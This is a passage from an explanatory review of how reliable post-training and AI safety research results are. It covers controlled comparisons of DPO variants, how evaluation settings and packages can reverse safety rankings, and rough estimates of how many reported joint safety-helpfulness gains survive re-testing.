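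### Variants of a single method

DPO has many variants, including several successors to Safe RLHF. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) compared DPO with 19 general-purpose variants on school mathematics. Li trained the same 1.5B Qwen model five times with each method, using the same data and optimiser.

None of the variants was significantly better than the original, DPO, and one, SimPO, was significantly worse, by 11.5 points. With 19 comparisons, chance alone would probably produce an apparent winner, so Li required a *p*-value below 0.05/19, or about 0.0026. ORPO scored 4.1 points higher than DPO but missed this threshold (*p* = 0.013). The experiment therefore can't rule out modest gains.

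The count may not apply to larger models either. In a smaller comparison of five methods on a 7B model, SimPO came first with 85.8%, ahead of DPO with 83.9%. Li used the same settings for all methods, which prevents a researcher from tuning a favourite more carefully but may suit some methods better than others.

Re-tests in other fields have had similar results. Li compares the result with a 2018 audit of generative adversarial networks, an older kind of image generator, in which Lucic and colleagues found that most variants did no better than the original under controlled conditions. Hochlehnert and colleagues cite further examples from continual learning, active learning and test-time adaptation, where simple, well-tuned baselines beat the methods produced by months of newer work.

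### Settings that change safety rankings

Safety re-tests face an extra difficulty, because reasonable choices about how to run a test can change which model looks safer. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *SafetyRepro*, tested three open assistants with 7 to 9 billion parameters on five alignment benchmarks. They varied the prompt template, the randomness of the output, the number of worked examples and the scoring method, which gave 48 combinations on most of the benchmarks. For each pair of models, they calculated how often the less common verdict occurred:

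reversal rate = smaller of (settings where A scores higher, settings where B scores higher) / all settings

If model A scores higher under 36 settings and model B under 12, the reversal rate is 12/48, or 25%. On every benchmark, changing the settings could reverse the order of at least one pair of models. On XSTest, the settings produced all six possible rankings of the three models, and the most conventional settings alone produced five.

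The researchers also ran one Qwen model through three popular evaluation packages with nominally the same settings. Its scores differed by up to 21.7 points on TruthfulQA and 22.7 on BBQ. The packages measure slightly different things, since one compares the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D while another scores the answers themselves. A researcher who copied a baseline score from an earlier paper and tested a new model with a different package could therefore report a 20-point gain even if the new model were no better.

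*SafetyRepro* shows that reversals are possible but doesn't measure how common they are in published work. It compared compressed versions of different models, and two copies of one model might respond to the settings more consistently.

A safety result can also reverse depending on how long researchers train the model. When Fraser and colleagues trained a Llama model on its own answers to one set of questions, it was safer after one pass through the data but slightly less safe than the original after more training. A paper that reported only the first checkpoint could have described this as a safety gain. Fraser and colleagues also found that training on ordinary answers written by others makes a model more harmful, and this result was much more consistent, appearing in every combination of model and dataset.

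### How often reported gains survive

No one appears to have systematically counted how many joint gains in safety and helpfulness remain when the baseline is stronger. *EvalSafetyGap* reviewed several strands of research on safety evaluation but did not calculate an overall effect, because the studies used such different benchmarks, threat models and judges. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) counts how often nine methodological pitfalls occur in papers on language models and security from 2023 and 2024, including papers on the models' own safety. A paper with a pitfall may still report a real gain, so this count can't be used to work out how many gains would remain.

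The failure rates from reasoning research can't simply be applied to safety. Chandak and colleagues chose popular papers, some with surprising claims, and such papers may fail more often than typical ones. The failures are also not independent. Five mixed methods all lost their lead in mathematics, but several had inherited the same faulty baseline, so they are much weaker evidence than five separate failures would be.

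The sources of error also differ between mathematics and safety research. A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem, but a harmlessness score depends on a policy and on the judge who applies it. A safety baseline may also be weak for a different reason, for example because it is evasive or has had no assistant training.

A joint gain has two parts, and both have to survive. Suppose that 60% of reported helpfulness gains and 60% of reported harmlessness gains are real. If the two are independent, the share of joint gains that survive is:

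0.6 × 0.6 = 36%

The share of papers that are right about both safety and helpfulness could be as high as 60% if the papers that are right about one are also right about the other, or as low as 20% if the failures overlap as little as possible. One can improve without the other, as in OpenAI's automated test of its matched pair, where helpfulness on malicious prompts rose but safety did not.

Any count would also need a rule for gains that shrink. The improvement from correct rewards in *Spurious Rewards* falls from 29 points to about 14 when measured from the standardised starting score, and readers might disagree about whether that gain survived.

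A better estimate would require fair re-tests of a random sample of papers that report joint gains. If about half the gains in a sample of 30 papers survived, the margin of error would be about 18 percentage points. A sample that size would be large enough to detect that nearly all joint gains survive or that nearly all fail, but too small to tell whether a majority survive if the true rate is near one half.
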